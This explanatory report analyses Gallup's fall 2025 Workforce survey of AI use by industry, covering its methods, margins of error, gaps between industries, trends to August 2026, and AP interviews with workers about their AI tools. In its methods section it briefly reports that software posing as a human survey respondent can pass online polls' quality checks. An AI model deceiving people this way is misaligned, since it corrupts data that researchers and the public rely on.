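# AI use by industry in Gallup's fall 2025 Workforce survey

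## How Gallup asks workers about AI

In fall 2025, 46% of employed US adults told the polling company Gallup that they used artificial intelligence (AI) in their jobs at least a few times a year. The share was 77% among technology workers and 33% among retail workers.

Gallup began asking American workers about AI in 2023, some months after ChatGPT came out, when 21% used AI at work at least a few times a year. It repeated the question once a year until spring 2025 and has asked it every quarter since. Gallup published the fall 2025 results in January 2026 in Kemp's *Frequent Use of AI in the Workplace Continued to Rise in Q4*. The same month, O'Brien and Sanders's *Meet a 70-year-old Home Depot store associate who uses AI* (2026) reported the survey for the Associated Press, along with interviews with workers. The share of workers who use AI at least a few times a year has risen since the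 fall survey, reaching 53% in August 2026, according to Gallup's tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### Who answers

The respondents belong to the Gallup Panel, a standing group of roughly 100,000 US adults who have agreed to take surveys. Gallup started the panel in 2004 and recruits members by contacting random telephone numbers and home addresses. People cannot sign themselves up. Many online polls instead use opt-in panels, which recruit through sources such as advertisements and customer lists. Gallup points out that nobody knows how likely a given person was to end up in an opt-in panel's sample, and pollsters need that probability to weight the answers properly. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026), a working paper built on the Gallup Panel's AI questions, raises a newer concern about online surveys, citing work by Westwood (2025) showing that software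 posing as a human respondent can pass their usual quality checks.

Most people whom Gallup randomly invites to join its Panel decline. Gallup (2022) put the typical recruitment rate at about 10%, and the typical response rate for a 15-minute survey that stays open for a week at about 40%. At those rates, about four in every hundred people invited end up in a given survey, or fewer after accounting for members who have since left. The fall 2025 survey stayed open for two weeks, so its response rate may differ. Members under 30 leave more often than average, as do those with a high school education or less, Black and Hispanic members, and Spanish speakers. Gallup pays for most completed surveys, around $5 on average, and sometimes pays more to groups that tend not to answer.

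Weighting partly corrects for differences between the sample and the adult population. Gallup first gives each respondent a weight that reflects their chance of selection. It then adjusts the weights until the sample matches the adult population on gender, age, race, Hispanic ethnicity, education and region, using the government's Current Population Survey as the target. If people without a college degree made up 60% of adults but only half of respondents, each of their answers would count 1.2 times and each graduate's answer 0.8 times. Adjusting for education matters a good deal because Makridis finds that graduates are more likely to use AI at work every week. But Gallup does not adjust for industry or occupation. If a retail chain's office staff answer surveys more readily than its cashiers, the weights correct for this only to the extent that the two groups differ in education, age and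 the other traits Gallup adjusts for.

The survey covers people aged 18 and over who work full time or part time for an organization in the United States. This excludes self-employed people, such as freelancers. Because Gallup runs this survey only on the web, it also excludes workers who do not go online. Gallup can reach about 80,000 of the Panel's members by email, and for other surveys it can contact the rest by mail or telephone. Gallup stressed in 2022 that leaving out people without internet access matters most when a survey's topic is related to internet use, and AI use at work is clearly such a topic. Workers who do not go online probably use very little AI, so their absence should raise the national figure somewhat, and perhaps have a larger effect in industries with few desk jobs.

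For the fall 2025 round, Gallup surveyed 22,368 employed adults between October 30 and November 13. O'Brien and Sanders give a margin of sampling error (the uncertainty from surveying a sample instead of everyone) of plus or minus one percentage point for the full sample. The margin for a single industry is wider because it has fewer respondents. For a simple random sample of n people and a share near 50%, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(0.25/n). With 1,000 respondents, that is about three points either way, before any allowance for weighting. Neither Kemp nor the Associated Press gives the number of respondents in each industry, and those numbers may be smaller than one would expect from a sample of 22,368. Makridis, who works with the individual answers, counts only about 10,000 respondents to the AI questions in each quarter. That is enough for a national margin of about one point, but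 when the respondents are divided among ten or more industries, some of the smaller industries have a margin of several points.

### The question and the three kinds of user

Gallup first shows respondents a definition of AI, reproduced by Makridis, that covers any case in which "a computer does or enhances a task that is normally performed by a person". It then asks, "How often do you use artificial intelligence in your role". There are seven possible answers, starting with "daily" and ending with "never". The five in between are a few times a week, a month or a year, once a year, and less often than that.

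Gallup sorts these answers into three overlapping groups. "Total users" use AI in their role at least a few times a year, "frequent users" use it at least a few times a week, and daily users are those who chose the first answer. Daily users also count as frequent and total users, so the three percentages should not be added together.

| Answer | Share of workers, fall 2025 | How Gallup counts them |
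|---|---|---|
| Daily | 12% | Daily, frequent and total users |
| A few times a week | 14% | Frequent and total users |
| A few times a month, or a few times a year | 20% | Total users |
| Once a year, or less often than that | About 5% | Not users |
| Never | 49% | Not users |

Gallup's published figures are 46% for total users, 26% for frequent users, 12% for daily users and 49% for "never". The other rows are calculated by subtraction, and rounding could shift each of them by a point. Total users and "never" do not add up to 100% because about 5% of workers are in neither group. Most of these workers answered "once a year" or "less often than once a year", which is too rare for Gallup to count them as users. Makridis groups them with the workers who answered "never", so the share of non-users in the working paper is slightly larger than Gallup's 49%. The paper also includes only respondents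 aged 20 to 65. Its share of frequent users for the same quarter is 25.0%, one point below Gallup's.

The "total users" category is broad, covering both a worker who has asked a chatbot for help three times since January and a programmer who has an AI assistant open all day. Total use also changed less than frequent or daily use in late 2025. In August, as Kemp reported in *AI Use at Work Rises*, total use was 45%, frequent use 23% and daily use 10%. Becker's Hospital Review's *Employee-leader AI use gap persists* describes all three as having risen by the fall, whereas Kemp calls total use flat. Kemp's description is safer because a change from 45% to 46% is well within sampling error. The three-point rise in frequent use is harder to attribute to chance.

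Gallup asks about the worker's own use of AI, whoever supplies the tool. In the same survey, 38% of employees said their organization had integrated AI to improve its work, 41% said it had not, and 21% did not know. Even if everyone in the first group used AI, they would account for only 38 of the 46 points, so at least 8% of workers were using AI in organizations that had not adopted it as far as they knew. Some of them presumably used a chatbot on a personal account, and others may have used a tool their employer had provided without announcing a policy.

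### Industry and occupation

Kemp breaks the results down into ten industries: technology, finance, colleges and universities, professional services, K-12 education (kindergarten to twelfth grade), community or social services, government or public policy, health care, manufacturing, and retail. Industry refers to the employer's business rather than the worker's occupation, so a bank's programmer works in finance and a payroll clerk at a software company works in technology. Each industry figure is an average over very different jobs. An industry's figure can be high because it has many desk jobs or because people in the same kind of job use AI more there than elsewhere.

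A different Gallup survey, the *Questionnaire American Upskilling Survey* (2021), asked about industry and occupation separately. One question asked which of 22 categories best described the organization where the respondent worked, and the next asked which occupation best described the respondent's role there. The 22 categories resembled the government's industry codes. Schools and universities shared a category, as did health care and social assistance. Technology had no category of its own, so software companies fell under "Information" and IT consultants fell under professional services.

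The ten industries in the AI results clearly come from a different list. Gallup's methods note on the AI figures omits the wording of the industry question. That wording matters most for technology, which Kemp labels "technology or information systems" in the summer 2025 results. A programmer in the IT department of a hospital or a bank might well pick that label, even if the question asks about the employer.

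The working paper reports industries and occupations separately. For occupations, Makridis matches job titles to the government's occupation codes. In early 2026, about 57% of people in computer and mathematical jobs were frequent users, compared with about 60% in the industry that the paper calls "Technology/Math". One would expect the industry's share to be lower, since technology companies also employ receptionists, recruiters and salespeople. Those employees may use AI nearly as much as the programmers around them. Or many respondents may choose their industry based on the work they do, in which case the technology figure partly reflects technical jobs at companies in other industries. These two figures alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

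The ten industries Gallup published also don't cover the whole economy. Kemp's breakdown leaves out construction, transportation, farming, hotels and restaurants. Retail ranked last among the ten, but industries outside the breakdown may have ranked lower. Makridis includes a group for hospitality, travel and food, which had a smaller share of frequent users than retail in early 2026.

### What workers may not count

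Gallup's definition of AI is very broad if taken literally. It covers spell-checkers and spreadsheets that add up a column, since both do tasks that people once did. Nearly everyone who works at a computer would then be a daily user. Half of all workers answered "never", so they must have had something narrower in mind.

Lau and Nugroho's *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* describes long interviews with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom in late 2025, held to test draft questions for a worldwide poll. Asked what AI meant to them, people generally talked about chatbots and often left out search tools, smart home devices and the prediction systems that businesses run. An abstract definition, similar to the one in the Workforce survey, confused people more than it helped them, so Gallup chose a definition for the worldwide poll that names particular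 tools and uses, such as writing text or creating images. The interviews included no Americans and tested somewhat different wording from the Workforce survey's, but the American answers fit the pattern. Kemp reported that more than six in ten workers who used AI in their roles named chatbots or virtual assistants. Writing and editing tools came next at 36%, and coding assistants reached 14%. The Workforce figures therefore seem to be mainly about generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code on request.

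The top answer, "daily," covers both people who use AI once a day and people who use it many times a day. In the same interviews, Lau and Nugroho found that these two groups differed strongly in how they used AI and how they felt about it. The worldwide poll now separates them, but the Workforce survey's 12% figure for daily use includes both.

Anton Dahbura, co-director of the Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy, said in WCBM's *AI use on the job rising, but fast adoption faces speed bumps* that Gallup's workplace figures probably understate AI use because AI is fast becoming part of ordinary business applications. Workers can't report using AI features they don't know about, and if they think mostly of chatbots, they will tend to overlook AI inside other software.

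Any undercount is probably larger in some industries than in others, which would distort comparisons between them. A programmer who asks a coding assistant for a function knows that AI wrote it, but a store clerk restocking from a list on a handheld device may not know whether AI drew up the list. A nurse who gets an automatic alert about a patient may not know whether AI produced it either. Some of the gap between technology and retail could therefore reflect what workers notice, as well as any difference in what they use, and a single question about frequency cannot separate the two.

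## What workers in each industry told Gallup

Reported AI use differs widely between industries, though some of the difference may come from AI that workers fail to notice. Technology is highest and retail is lowest. Most of the other industries fall into two clusters, one a little above 60% and the other a little above 40%.

### The ten industries in fall 2025

| Industry | Total users | Frequent users | Daily users |
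|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 77% | 57% | 31% |
| Finance | 64% | 40% | – |
| Colleges and universities | 63% | – | – |
| Professional services | 62% | 36% | 16% |
| K-12 education | 56% | – | – |
| Community or social services | 43% | – | – |
| Government or public policy | 42% | – | – |
| Manufacturing | 41% | – | – |
| Health care | 41% | 25% | 13% |
| Retail | 33% | 19% | 10% |
| All employees | 46% | 26% | 12% |

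Most of these figures come from Kemp's January article, which gives one range, about 41% to 43%, for community services, government, health care and manufacturing. *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector*, by Makridis, gives the frequent-use figure for finance, and Becker's Hospital Review gives all the figures for health care. A dash means none of the three articles gives the share.

The national average of 46% doesn't describe any of the ten industries well, because five are at 56% or higher and five are at 43% or lower. The order within each group means little. Finance, colleges and professional services, for example, are within two points of one another, so another survey taken the same week could easily have ranked them differently.

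The table has no frequent-use figure for government, but Makridis gives one for public-sector employees, of whom 43% were total users and 21% were frequent users. The two groups overlap but differ, since public school teachers work in the public sector but presumably belong to K-12 education in Gallup's list of industries. In the private sector, 41% were total users and 25% were frequent users. The article probably counts a different set of respondents from the national figures, because no average of 41% and 43% can equal the national total of 46%. Its frequent-use figure for retail matches Kemp's, however, which is some reassurance that the 40% for finance belongs in the same table.

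News reports rounded the technology figures. O'Brien and Sanders wrote that "about 6 in 10" technology workers use AI frequently and about 3 in 10 use it daily, where Gallup had 57% and 31%. Rounding to the nearest tenth is fine for a rough idea of the level, but it matters more to anyone tracking change. Frequent use was 50% in August, so reading "6 in 10" as 60% would make the rise ten points instead of seven. Jacobs's report for the technology site TechSpot, *Use of AI in the workplace triples in two years*, dropped the "about" and gave the national 26% as "nearly one in four", although it is slightly more than that.

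### How often users use AI

An industry can have a low share of frequent users because few of its workers use AI at all, or because the workers who use it do so only occasionally. Dividing frequent users by total users helps distinguish between these explanations.

| Industry | Frequent users as a share of total users | Daily users as a share of total users |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | 74% | 40% |
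| Finance | 63% | – |
| Health care | 61% | 32% |
| Professional services | 58% | 26% |
| Retail | 58% | 30% |
| All employees | 57% | 26% |

Among workers who use AI, about three in four in technology use it at least a few times a week, compared with around six in ten in the other four industries. Retail workers are much less likely to use AI than professional services workers, but those who do seem to use it about as often.

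Retail has a smaller share of frequent AI users than technology mostly because fewer of its workers use AI at all. In retail, 33% of workers use AI, and about 58% of those users are frequent users. In technology, the figures are 77% and 74%. If retail matched technology only in the proportion of users who are frequent, about 24% of retail workers would be frequent users, five points more than the actual 19%. If it matched technology only in total use, about 44% would be, which is 25 points more. The difference in total use accounts for nearly all of the gap between retail and professional services.

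That arithmetic doesn't predict what would happen if more retail workers took up AI. The third who already use it may be those with the most reason to, such as buyers, managers and office staff, while a cashier who started using it might do so only twice a year. Something similar may have happened nationally when AI use first spread, as frequent users fell from 52% of all users in 2023 to 44% in 2024 because occasional users increased faster.

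Among workers who use AI, 30% in retail use it daily, compared with 26% in professional services, but this difference is too small to rely on. If Gallup had 500 respondents in each industry, only about 165 of those in retail would be AI users, and the margin of error on the difference would be eight or nine points. The 16-point difference in frequent use between AI users in technology and those in retail would be reliable even with samples that small.

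Coding probably explains part of technology's lead. In Kemp's summer article, 22% of frequent users had used a coding assistant at work, compared with 8% of less frequent users. A year later, Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* reported that 77% of people who used AI for coding said it had improved their productivity, compared with 68% of those who used it for writing and editing. People who write code for much of the day have many chances to use these tools, and few retail jobs have a comparable task. These figures don't show how much of the difference between the industries is due to coding.

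Public-sector workers show the opposite pattern. Many use AI, but they use it less often. By Makridis's figures, about 49% of public-sector users were frequent users, compared with 61% in the private sector. If government as an industry is similar, its 42% total use makes it look closer to health care than it is when only frequent use is compared.

### Gaps in points and as ratios

How large the gap between technology and retail looks depends on the measure of use and on whether one subtracts or divides.

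| Measure | Technology | Retail | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total users | 77% | 33% | 44 points | 2.3 |
| Frequent users | 57% | 19% | 38 points | 3.0 |
| Daily users | 31% | 10% | 21 points | 3.1 |

The gap in percentage points is half as large for daily use as for total use, but the ratio is higher. Daily use is less common in every industry, which leaves less room for a difference in points, but AI users in technology are more likely to use it daily, so the ratio rises.

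Percentage-point differences are more useful than ratios for counting people. Among 1,000 technology workers there were about 440 more AI users than among 1,000 retail workers, and about 210 more daily users. Ratios are better for comparing the chances of two individuals, though they change if one counts the people who don't use AI. Retail workers were 2.9 times as likely as technology workers not to use it (67% versus 23%). It is accurate to say that technology workers were "three times as likely" to use AI frequently or daily, but the phrase is too strong for total use.

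How much a gap appears to grow also depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. Between August and the fall, frequent use rose from 50% to 57% in technology and from 18% to 19% in retail. The difference between the two industries grew by almost a fifth, from 32 points to 38, while the ratio grew by less than a tenth, from 2.8 to 3.0.

### From 2023 to fall 2025

The large gaps are fairly recent. In 2023, 21% of all employees were total users and 11% were frequent users, so only a quite small industry could have been far ahead. O'Brien and Sanders describe the growth among technology workers between 2024 and 2025 as "explosive". Makridis reports total use in the public sector of 17% in 2023, 28% in 2024 and 43% in fall 2025, so more than half of that rise came after spring 2024.

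Most of the growth over this period was among office workers. According to Gallup's *AI Use at Work Has Nearly Doubled in Two Years*, published in 2025, frequent use among white-collar employees rose 12 points in a year, to 27%. Among production and front-line workers, it fell from 11% in 2023 to 9% in 2025. These figures cover types of job, not industries, but they help interpret the retail figure. Frequent use in retail was 18% by August 2025, twice the spring figure for front-line workers. Either retail's front-line staff use AI more than front-line staff elsewhere, or retailers' office employees raise the average considerably.

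Gallup's articles and Axios' *The jobs where people are using AI the most* (2025), which uses Gallup's data, allow a comparison across at least part of 2025 for six industries.

| Industry | Frequent, spring | Frequent, August | Frequent, fall | Total, August | Total, fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 50% | 50% | 57% | 76% | 77% |
| Finance | 32% | 33% | 40% | 58% | 64% |
| Professional services | 34% | 30% | 36% | 57% | 62% |
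| Health care | – | 21% | 25% | 37% | 41% |
| Manufacturing | – | 18% | – | 38% | 41% |
| Retail | – | 18% | 19% | 33% | 33% |

From August to the fall, total AI use rose six percentage points in finance, five in professional services, four in health care, three in manufacturing and one in technology. It did not change in retail. Kemp concludes that the rises in finance and professional services widened the existing gaps with industries that use AI less. Retail did fall further behind finance, from 25 points to 31. But finance also moved closer to technology, the industry with the highest use, going from 18 points behind to 13.

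Total use among all employees rose by only one point over the same months, even though it rose by three points or more in four of the six industries. Unless part of the rise in those four is noise, use among other workers must have risen very little or fallen overall.

Some of the change between surveys may be noise. In professional services, frequent AI use fell from 34% in spring to 30% in August, then rose to 36% in fall. The national figure rose four points between spring and August, and it's hard to think of a reason why consultants and lawyers would have used AI less that summer. From spring to fall, frequent use rose only two points in professional services, compared with eight in finance and seven in technology.

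Workers in industries that use AI more are not always more worried about losing their jobs. In spring 2025, Gallup asked employees how likely automation, robots or AI were to eliminate their jobs within five years. Overall, 15% said this was very or somewhat likely, compared with 21% in technology, 20% in finance and 21% in retail. The question covered automation and robots as well as AI, so retail workers may have been thinking of self-checkout as much as chatbots.

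### Sampling error in a single industry

The reliability of these changes depends on the number of respondents in each industry, which Gallup's articles do not give. If a plausible 5% of respondents work in finance, that would be about 1,100 people in the full fall sample of 22,368, but only about 500 in the working paper's count of roughly 10,000.

With 500 respondents, the 95% margin on finance's 64% is 1.96 × √(0.64 × 0.36 / 500), or 4.2 points. The true share could plausibly lie anywhere from about 60% to 68%. A change between two surveys has a wider margin, because both figures contain error:

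1.96 × √(0.58 × 0.42 / 500 + 0.64 × 0.36 / 500) = 6.0 points

Total AI use in finance rose six points, from 58% to 64%, the largest rise in total use that Gallup reported. With 500 respondents in each survey, that rise would be at the limit of what chance could produce.

For a change in an industry's share from p₁ to p₂ to exceed its margin of error, the number of respondents needed from that industry in each survey is 1.96² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

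| Change from August to fall 2025 | From | To | Respondents needed in each survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, frequent use | 33% | 40% | 360 |
| Technology, frequent use | 50% | 57% | 390 |
| Professional services, frequent use | 30% | 36% | 470 |
| Finance, total use | 58% | 64% | 510 |
| Professional services, total use | 57% | 62% | 740 |
| Health care, frequent use | 21% | 25% | 850 |
| Health care, total use | 37% | 41% | 1,140 |
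| Manufacturing, total use | 38% | 41% | 2,040 |
| Retail, frequent use | 18% | 19% | 11,600 |
| Technology, total use | 76% | 77% | 13,800 |

With 500 respondents, only the three increases in frequent use at the top of the table are large enough to distinguish from no change. With 1,100, both increases in finance and both in professional services are large enough, as are the increases in frequent use in technology and health care. Detecting manufacturing's three-point change would require a much larger sample. The one-point changes in technology and retail are indistinguishable from no change at any sample size Gallup could have had.

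Weighting makes a sample less informative than its size suggests. If it cut the effective number by a third, 1,100 respondents would be as informative as about 730, and the rise in total use in professional services would fall just short of the 95% margin. But some Panel members probably answered both surveys, which would reduce the error in the change, because much of it cancels out when the same people answer twice. Gallup also tracks three measures in ten industries, which makes 30 quarterly changes. Even if nothing had happened, one or two of them would be expected to exceed a 95% margin, and those are the most likely to be reported in an article.

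The gaps between industries are much more reliable. If each industry had 500 respondents, the margin of error on the 44-point gap between technology and retail would be less than six points. Retail's eight-point gap with health care and manufacturing would also exceed its margin, though not by much. The six-point gap between professional services and K-12 education would be borderline.

### Did AI use level off?

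In January 2026, several writers suggested that AI adoption might be reaching a plateau. O'Brien and Sanders wrote that adoption among technology workers "could be starting to plateau". Jacobs went further and suggested that some high-skilled sectors may have reached saturation. Kemp wrote that growth in total users was leveling in industries such as technology, while people who already used AI were using it more. Kemp's article also said that adoption appeared to be slowing across the workforce as a whole.

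Gallup has since published three more sets of national figures. The February figures are in Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, the spring figures are in Kemp's article on organizational adoption, and the August figures are on Gallup's tracking page.

| Survey | Total users | Frequent users | Daily users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | 21% | 11% | – |
| Spring 2024 | 27% | 12% | 4% |
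| Spring 2025 | 40% | 19% | 8% |
| August 2025 | 45% | 23% | 10% |
| Fall 2025 | 46% | 26% | 12% |
| February 2026 | 50% | 28% | 13% |
| Spring 2026 | 52% | 30% | 15% |
| August 2026 | 53% | 32% | 16% |

Total use was flat in the fall quarter, then rose four points in the next, the largest quarterly increase since summer 2025. It rose two points and then one point in the two quarters after that, so growth in the number of users may be slowing now, half a year after the talk of a plateau. A slowdown would be expected eventually, since about half of employees already use AI.

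Regular use shows no such slowdown. Frequent use rose seven points in the year to spring 2025 and 11 points in the year to spring 2026. Daily use rose four points and then seven over the same periods. Frequent users made up 57% of all users in fall 2025 and 60% in August 2026, so the people who use AI are using it more often, as Kemp had said of the technology industry.

Employers may have contributed to this. The share of employees who said their organization had integrated AI rose from 38% in fall 2025 to 49% in August 2026, and Kemp reports that six of those points came in a single quarter. Workers who had used a chatbot occasionally might well use AI more once it is built into their company's software. But total use rose only two points in the quarter of the six-point jump, so new tools do not seem to have brought in many new users right away.

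Gallup found that daily use in technology, where O'Brien and Sanders saw signs of a plateau, rose from 31% in the fall to 44% in August 2026. With 500 respondents in each survey, the margin on that change would be about six points, so the 13-point rise is very unlikely to be chance. Daily use in professional services rose from 16% to 24%, which would also exceed its margin. Neither industry had reached saturation if that term covers how often people use AI.

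The claim about total use in technology is harder to dismiss. At 77%, total use could rise by at most 23 points, and some technology companies' employees may have no use for AI in their work. It therefore has to level off, even if use keeps growing in other ways, such as frequency. This is a good reason to follow daily use in industries where AI is already common, and total use in those where it is not.

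Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* reports polling by the research organization Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos. The share of US adults who used AI on at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. Gallup's daily figure rose from 13% to 16% over about the same period. The Epoch AI poll includes adults without jobs and counts use at home, so personal use could explain much of the difference in growth. Neither poll supports the idea that regular use had stopped growing.

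Growth in daily use has been uneven across industries. In August 2026, daily use was 29% in finance and ranged from 8% to 17% across the seven industries other than technology, finance and professional services. Gallup's page gives only the range for those seven, which include retail. Daily use in retail was 10% in fall 2025, 21 points below technology, and by August the gap had grown to between 27 and 36 points. Technology's rate was 3.1 times retail's in the fall and between 2.6 and 5.5 times in August, so the ratio may have risen or fallen. Professional services also fell further behind technology in points, from 15 to 20, although the ratio slipped from 1.9 to 1.8.

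People who work in education seem less likely to use AI every day than people in other industries with similar total use. The fall table gives only total use for colleges, which was 63%, level with finance and professional services. In August 2026, at most 17% of college employees used AI every day, compared with 29% in finance and 24% in professional services. Daily use was also at most 17% in K-12 schools, where total use in the fall was 56%.

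## The workers interviewed by the Associated Press

Gallup's percentages give little idea of what a store clerk or a banker does with AI. O'Brien and Sanders interviewed four workers about this for the Associated Press report of January 25, 2026. Three use AI in their jobs, and the fourth, a pastor, tried a chatbot and was unimpressed. The reporters also spoke to Sam Manning, who researches how well different workers could adapt if AI disrupted their jobs.

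| Worker | Task | Tool | How often | Who provided it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene Walinski, 70, Home Depot store associate in Florida | Answering customers' questions about electrical supplies | An AI assistant, not named | About once an hour | Walinski, on his own phone |
| Andrea Tanzi, 28, Bank of America investment banker in New York | Synthesizing documents and data sets | AI tools, not named | Every day | Not stated |
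| Tanzi | Administrative tasks | Erica, the bank's internal chatbot | Not stated | Bank of America |
| Joyce Hatzidakis, 60, high school art teacher in California | Rewording messages to parents; recommendation letters | ChatGPT, later Google's Gemini | Not stated | Apparently Hatzidakis at first, then her school district |
| The Rev. Michael Bingham, Methodist pastor in Florida | A question about a medieval theologian | A chatbot, not named | One question mentioned | Not stated |

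### Gene Walinski and Home Depot

Walinski joined Home Depot in 2025 after decades in the car business, and works in the electrical department of its store in New Smyrna Beach. When customers ask about supplies he doesn't know well, he looks up the answer with an AI assistant on his phone. He told O'Brien and Sanders that without it, "there would be a lot of shrugged shoulders". Home Depot neither asked him to use AI nor tried to stop him.

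By then Home Depot had its own tool for this kind of question, though it had designed the tool for shoppers. *Unveiling Magic Apron* (2025) introduced Magic Apron in March 2025 as a set of generative AI tools on the company's website and app. It answers questions about products, summarizes customer reviews and works out how much material a project needs. Anyone with a phone could open it, so Walinski's unnamed assistant may have been Magic Apron or a general chatbot such as ChatGPT. The difference could affect the quality of the answers, since Magic Apron draws on Home Depot's own product data.

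Store employees had to wait longer than customers for Magic Apron. When it launched, Chain Store Age reported that Home Depot planned to let store and contact center employees use it to help customers. On January 11, 2026, two weeks before the Associated Press report, Home Depot (2026) announced more AI tools, built with Google Cloud, for customers and employees. But when Kell (2026) interviewed the company's executives in June for *How Home Depot is rebuilding retailing with AI*, chief information officer Angie Brown was still in the early stages of bringing Magic Apron to employees' smartphones. By then, Walinski had been using AI on the shop floor for at least five months.

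Office staff had better access to AI tools. Corporate employees at Home Depot's headquarters near Atlanta use Gemini Enterprise, a Google platform for automating business processes, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). They use it to predict bottlenecks in projects, draft marketing copy and check digital designs. About 18,000 people are based at the headquarters, and Home Depot put its whole workforce at more than 470,000 in April 2026. Even if everyone at headquarters used the platform, they would be less than 4% of the company's employees. Kell adds that office workers have Microsoft's Copilot assistant and that software developers use Anthropic's Claude, but doesn't say how many people use either.

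If other large retailers also give AI tools to office staff before store staff, that would help explain why so few retail workers use AI. It would also fit the earlier suggestion that office employees raise retail's average. Walinski's use of AI is evidence that some front-line staff also use it, without waiting for their employer to provide it.

Kell reports that machine learning algorithms guide the workflows of Home Depot's store employees, so they may also use AI without noticing it.

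Home Depot customers can now look up product information in the store themselves. In August 2026, WSB-TV's *Home Depot’s AI assistant will help you shop in store* (2026) reported that the company had launched Magic Apron for shoppers in all its US stores. Walinski had said in January that he was "not at all worried" about AI replacing him, because the human side makes a store like his work. Home Depot's public position is similar. Retail Dive quotes Jordan Broggi, the executive in charge of the tool, saying that associates "remain at the center of the shopping experience". It is too early to tell whether shoppers with the tool will ask staff fewer questions.

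They may well ask fewer of the simple questions. Broggi told Kell that when Magic Apron launched, "the consumers loved it and the pros hated it". It asked professional contractors questions that were too basic, and Home Depot took the professional version offline to improve it. An electrical department presumably serves electricians as well as homeowners, so an assistant that helps Walinski with one customer may be much less useful with the next.

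### Andrea Tanzi and Bank of America

Tanzi uses AI every day to synthesize documents and data sets that would otherwise take several hours to review, but O'Brien and Sanders don't name the tools. Tanzi also uses Erica for administrative tasks.

Bank of America uses the name Erica for more than one assistant. It launched the original in 2018 for customers, inside its mobile app. Erica for Employees followed in 2020, according to Bank of America's *AI Adoption by BofA's Global Workforce Improves Productivity, Client Service* (2025), and is presumably the one Tanzi uses. *Inside Bank of America's 'build once' AI strategy* (Lazzaro, 2026) describes how the bank reused Erica's underlying architecture for a range of customer and employee tools.

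The staff version began with technical support, such as resetting the password on a mobile device. Process Excellence Network's *Bank of America* reports that in 2023 the bank extended it to questions such as where to find payroll forms, tax forms and health benefits. In August 2025, Bank of America (2025) said the staff version would also start answering employees' questions about the bank's products and services that year. Most of these tasks are far simpler than synthesizing a set of documents.

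Bank of America said in August 2025 that over 90% of its employees had used the assistant and that calls to the IT service desk had halved. American Banker's *How Bank of America's Erica does the work of 11,000 people* gives figures of 95% of 213,000 employees and a 55% drop in calls. According to Bank of America (2026), 97% of employees had adopted the assistant between 2020 and October 2026.

These shares are far above Gallup's 64% for total use in finance, but they measure something else. The bank's 97% seems to include anyone who has tried the assistant in the past six years, even someone who only reset a password once and would not count as a user in Gallup's survey. Others may use Erica several times a year without thinking of it as AI. The bank's figure also covers staff in more than 35 countries, not just the United States, and Bank of America may be ahead of other financial firms.

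The bank's tools for particular jobs are a better guide to regular use. Bank of America says 19,000 software developers have a coding assistant, 18,000 customer service representatives get real-time guidance during their work, and 12,000 wealth management staff use AI for tasks around client meetings. These groups total 49,000 people, or 23% of about 210,000 employees. The bank does not say how often they use these tools. It credits the coding assistant with efficiency gains of over 20% but does not explain how it measured them.

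The bank also reports that its corporate and investment bankers use AI for research and preparing presentations, though it gives no number for them. Tanzi's document work sounds similar, and banks have good reason to keep clients' documents out of public chatbots, so the bank probably supplied that tool too.

Bank of America's staffing also helps explain why finance ranks so high. Its technology team has about 60,000 people, or 29% of all employees. Suppose that finance as a whole had the same proportion of technology staff, and that 57% of them were frequent users, as in Gallup's technology industry. For the industry's average to be 40%, the share among everyone else in finance would have to be:

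(40 − 0.29 × 57) / 0.71 ≈ 33%

That is seven points above the national average of 26%, while finance as a whole is 14 points above it. On these assumptions, technology staff would account for about half of finance's lead. The real proportion is probably smaller, since few financial firms are likely to have as large a share of technology staff. Some bank programmers may also have told Gallup that they work in technology, which would exclude them from the finance figure.

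### Joyce Hatzidakis and the Riverside schools

Hatzidakis began experimenting with chatbots to "clean up" her messages to parents. She writes a rough note, tells the chatbot what tone she wants, and has it edit the note again if the result isn't right. She told O'Brien and Sanders that she now gets fewer complaints from parents. She has also used AI for recommendation letters, because there are only so many ways to write that a student is creative.

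She started with ChatGPT and switched to Gemini when her school district made it the official tool. O'Brien and Sanders place her in Riverside, California, but don't name the district. Riverside Unified seems the most likely, but it could also be Alvord Unified, which covers the western part of Riverside, according to School News Roll Call (2024).

Riverside Unified's approach is at least consistent with her account. The Riverside Record reports that in July 2025 the district began offering employees an online course on AI to take in their own time. Those who complete it may use two of Google's AI tools in their work. The school board unanimously approved an AI policy that October, and its president asked the district to consider making the course compulsory. Steven Dunlap, the district's director of innovation and technology, said some employees were already using AI on their campuses.

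Citizen Portal's *Riverside board approves AI policy, authorizes pilots and staff training* (2025) has more detail on the same meeting, but AI wrote the article from a recording and the site warns that it may contain mistakes. It lists Gemini among the tools that teachers were trying. It also reports that district staff said they had enrolled thousands of employees in early training and tool access, though enrollment doesn't show how many of them went on to use AI or how often. The article says the district's existing licenses cover the AI tools built into Google's office software, while other products might cost extra. Cost may therefore be one reason a district would choose Gemini when its teachers had started with ChatGPT.

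Hatzidakis and some of Riverside Unified's staff experimented with AI on their own before their employers provided a tool. Bank of America built its chatbot, and its staff then began using it. Walinski's employer had adopted AI widely, but he still relied on his own phone.

Walinski's case also shows why the share of workers who bring their own AI to work could be higher than 8%. The earlier estimate of at least 8% covers only workers who used AI in organizations that had not adopted it as far as they knew. A Home Depot employee who knew about the headquarters software would tell Gallup that the company had integrated AI, and so would not be part of the 8% even if they used AI only on their own phone.

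### Michael Bingham

Bingham is the pastor of Faith Community Methodist Church in Jacksonville. He asked a chatbot about Anselm of Canterbury, a medieval theologian, and got what he called "gibberish". He said he would never ask a "soulless" machine to help write his sermons and relies on "the power of God" instead. He isn't worried about losing his job, because he thinks dying people want a human being to hold their hand.

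A better chatbot might answer the question about Anselm correctly, but it would not change his mind about sermons. Other workers have similar objections. In Gallup's February 2026 survey, many workers who don't use AI said they prefer to work without it, oppose it on ethical grounds or worry about the privacy of their data (Sanders, 2026).

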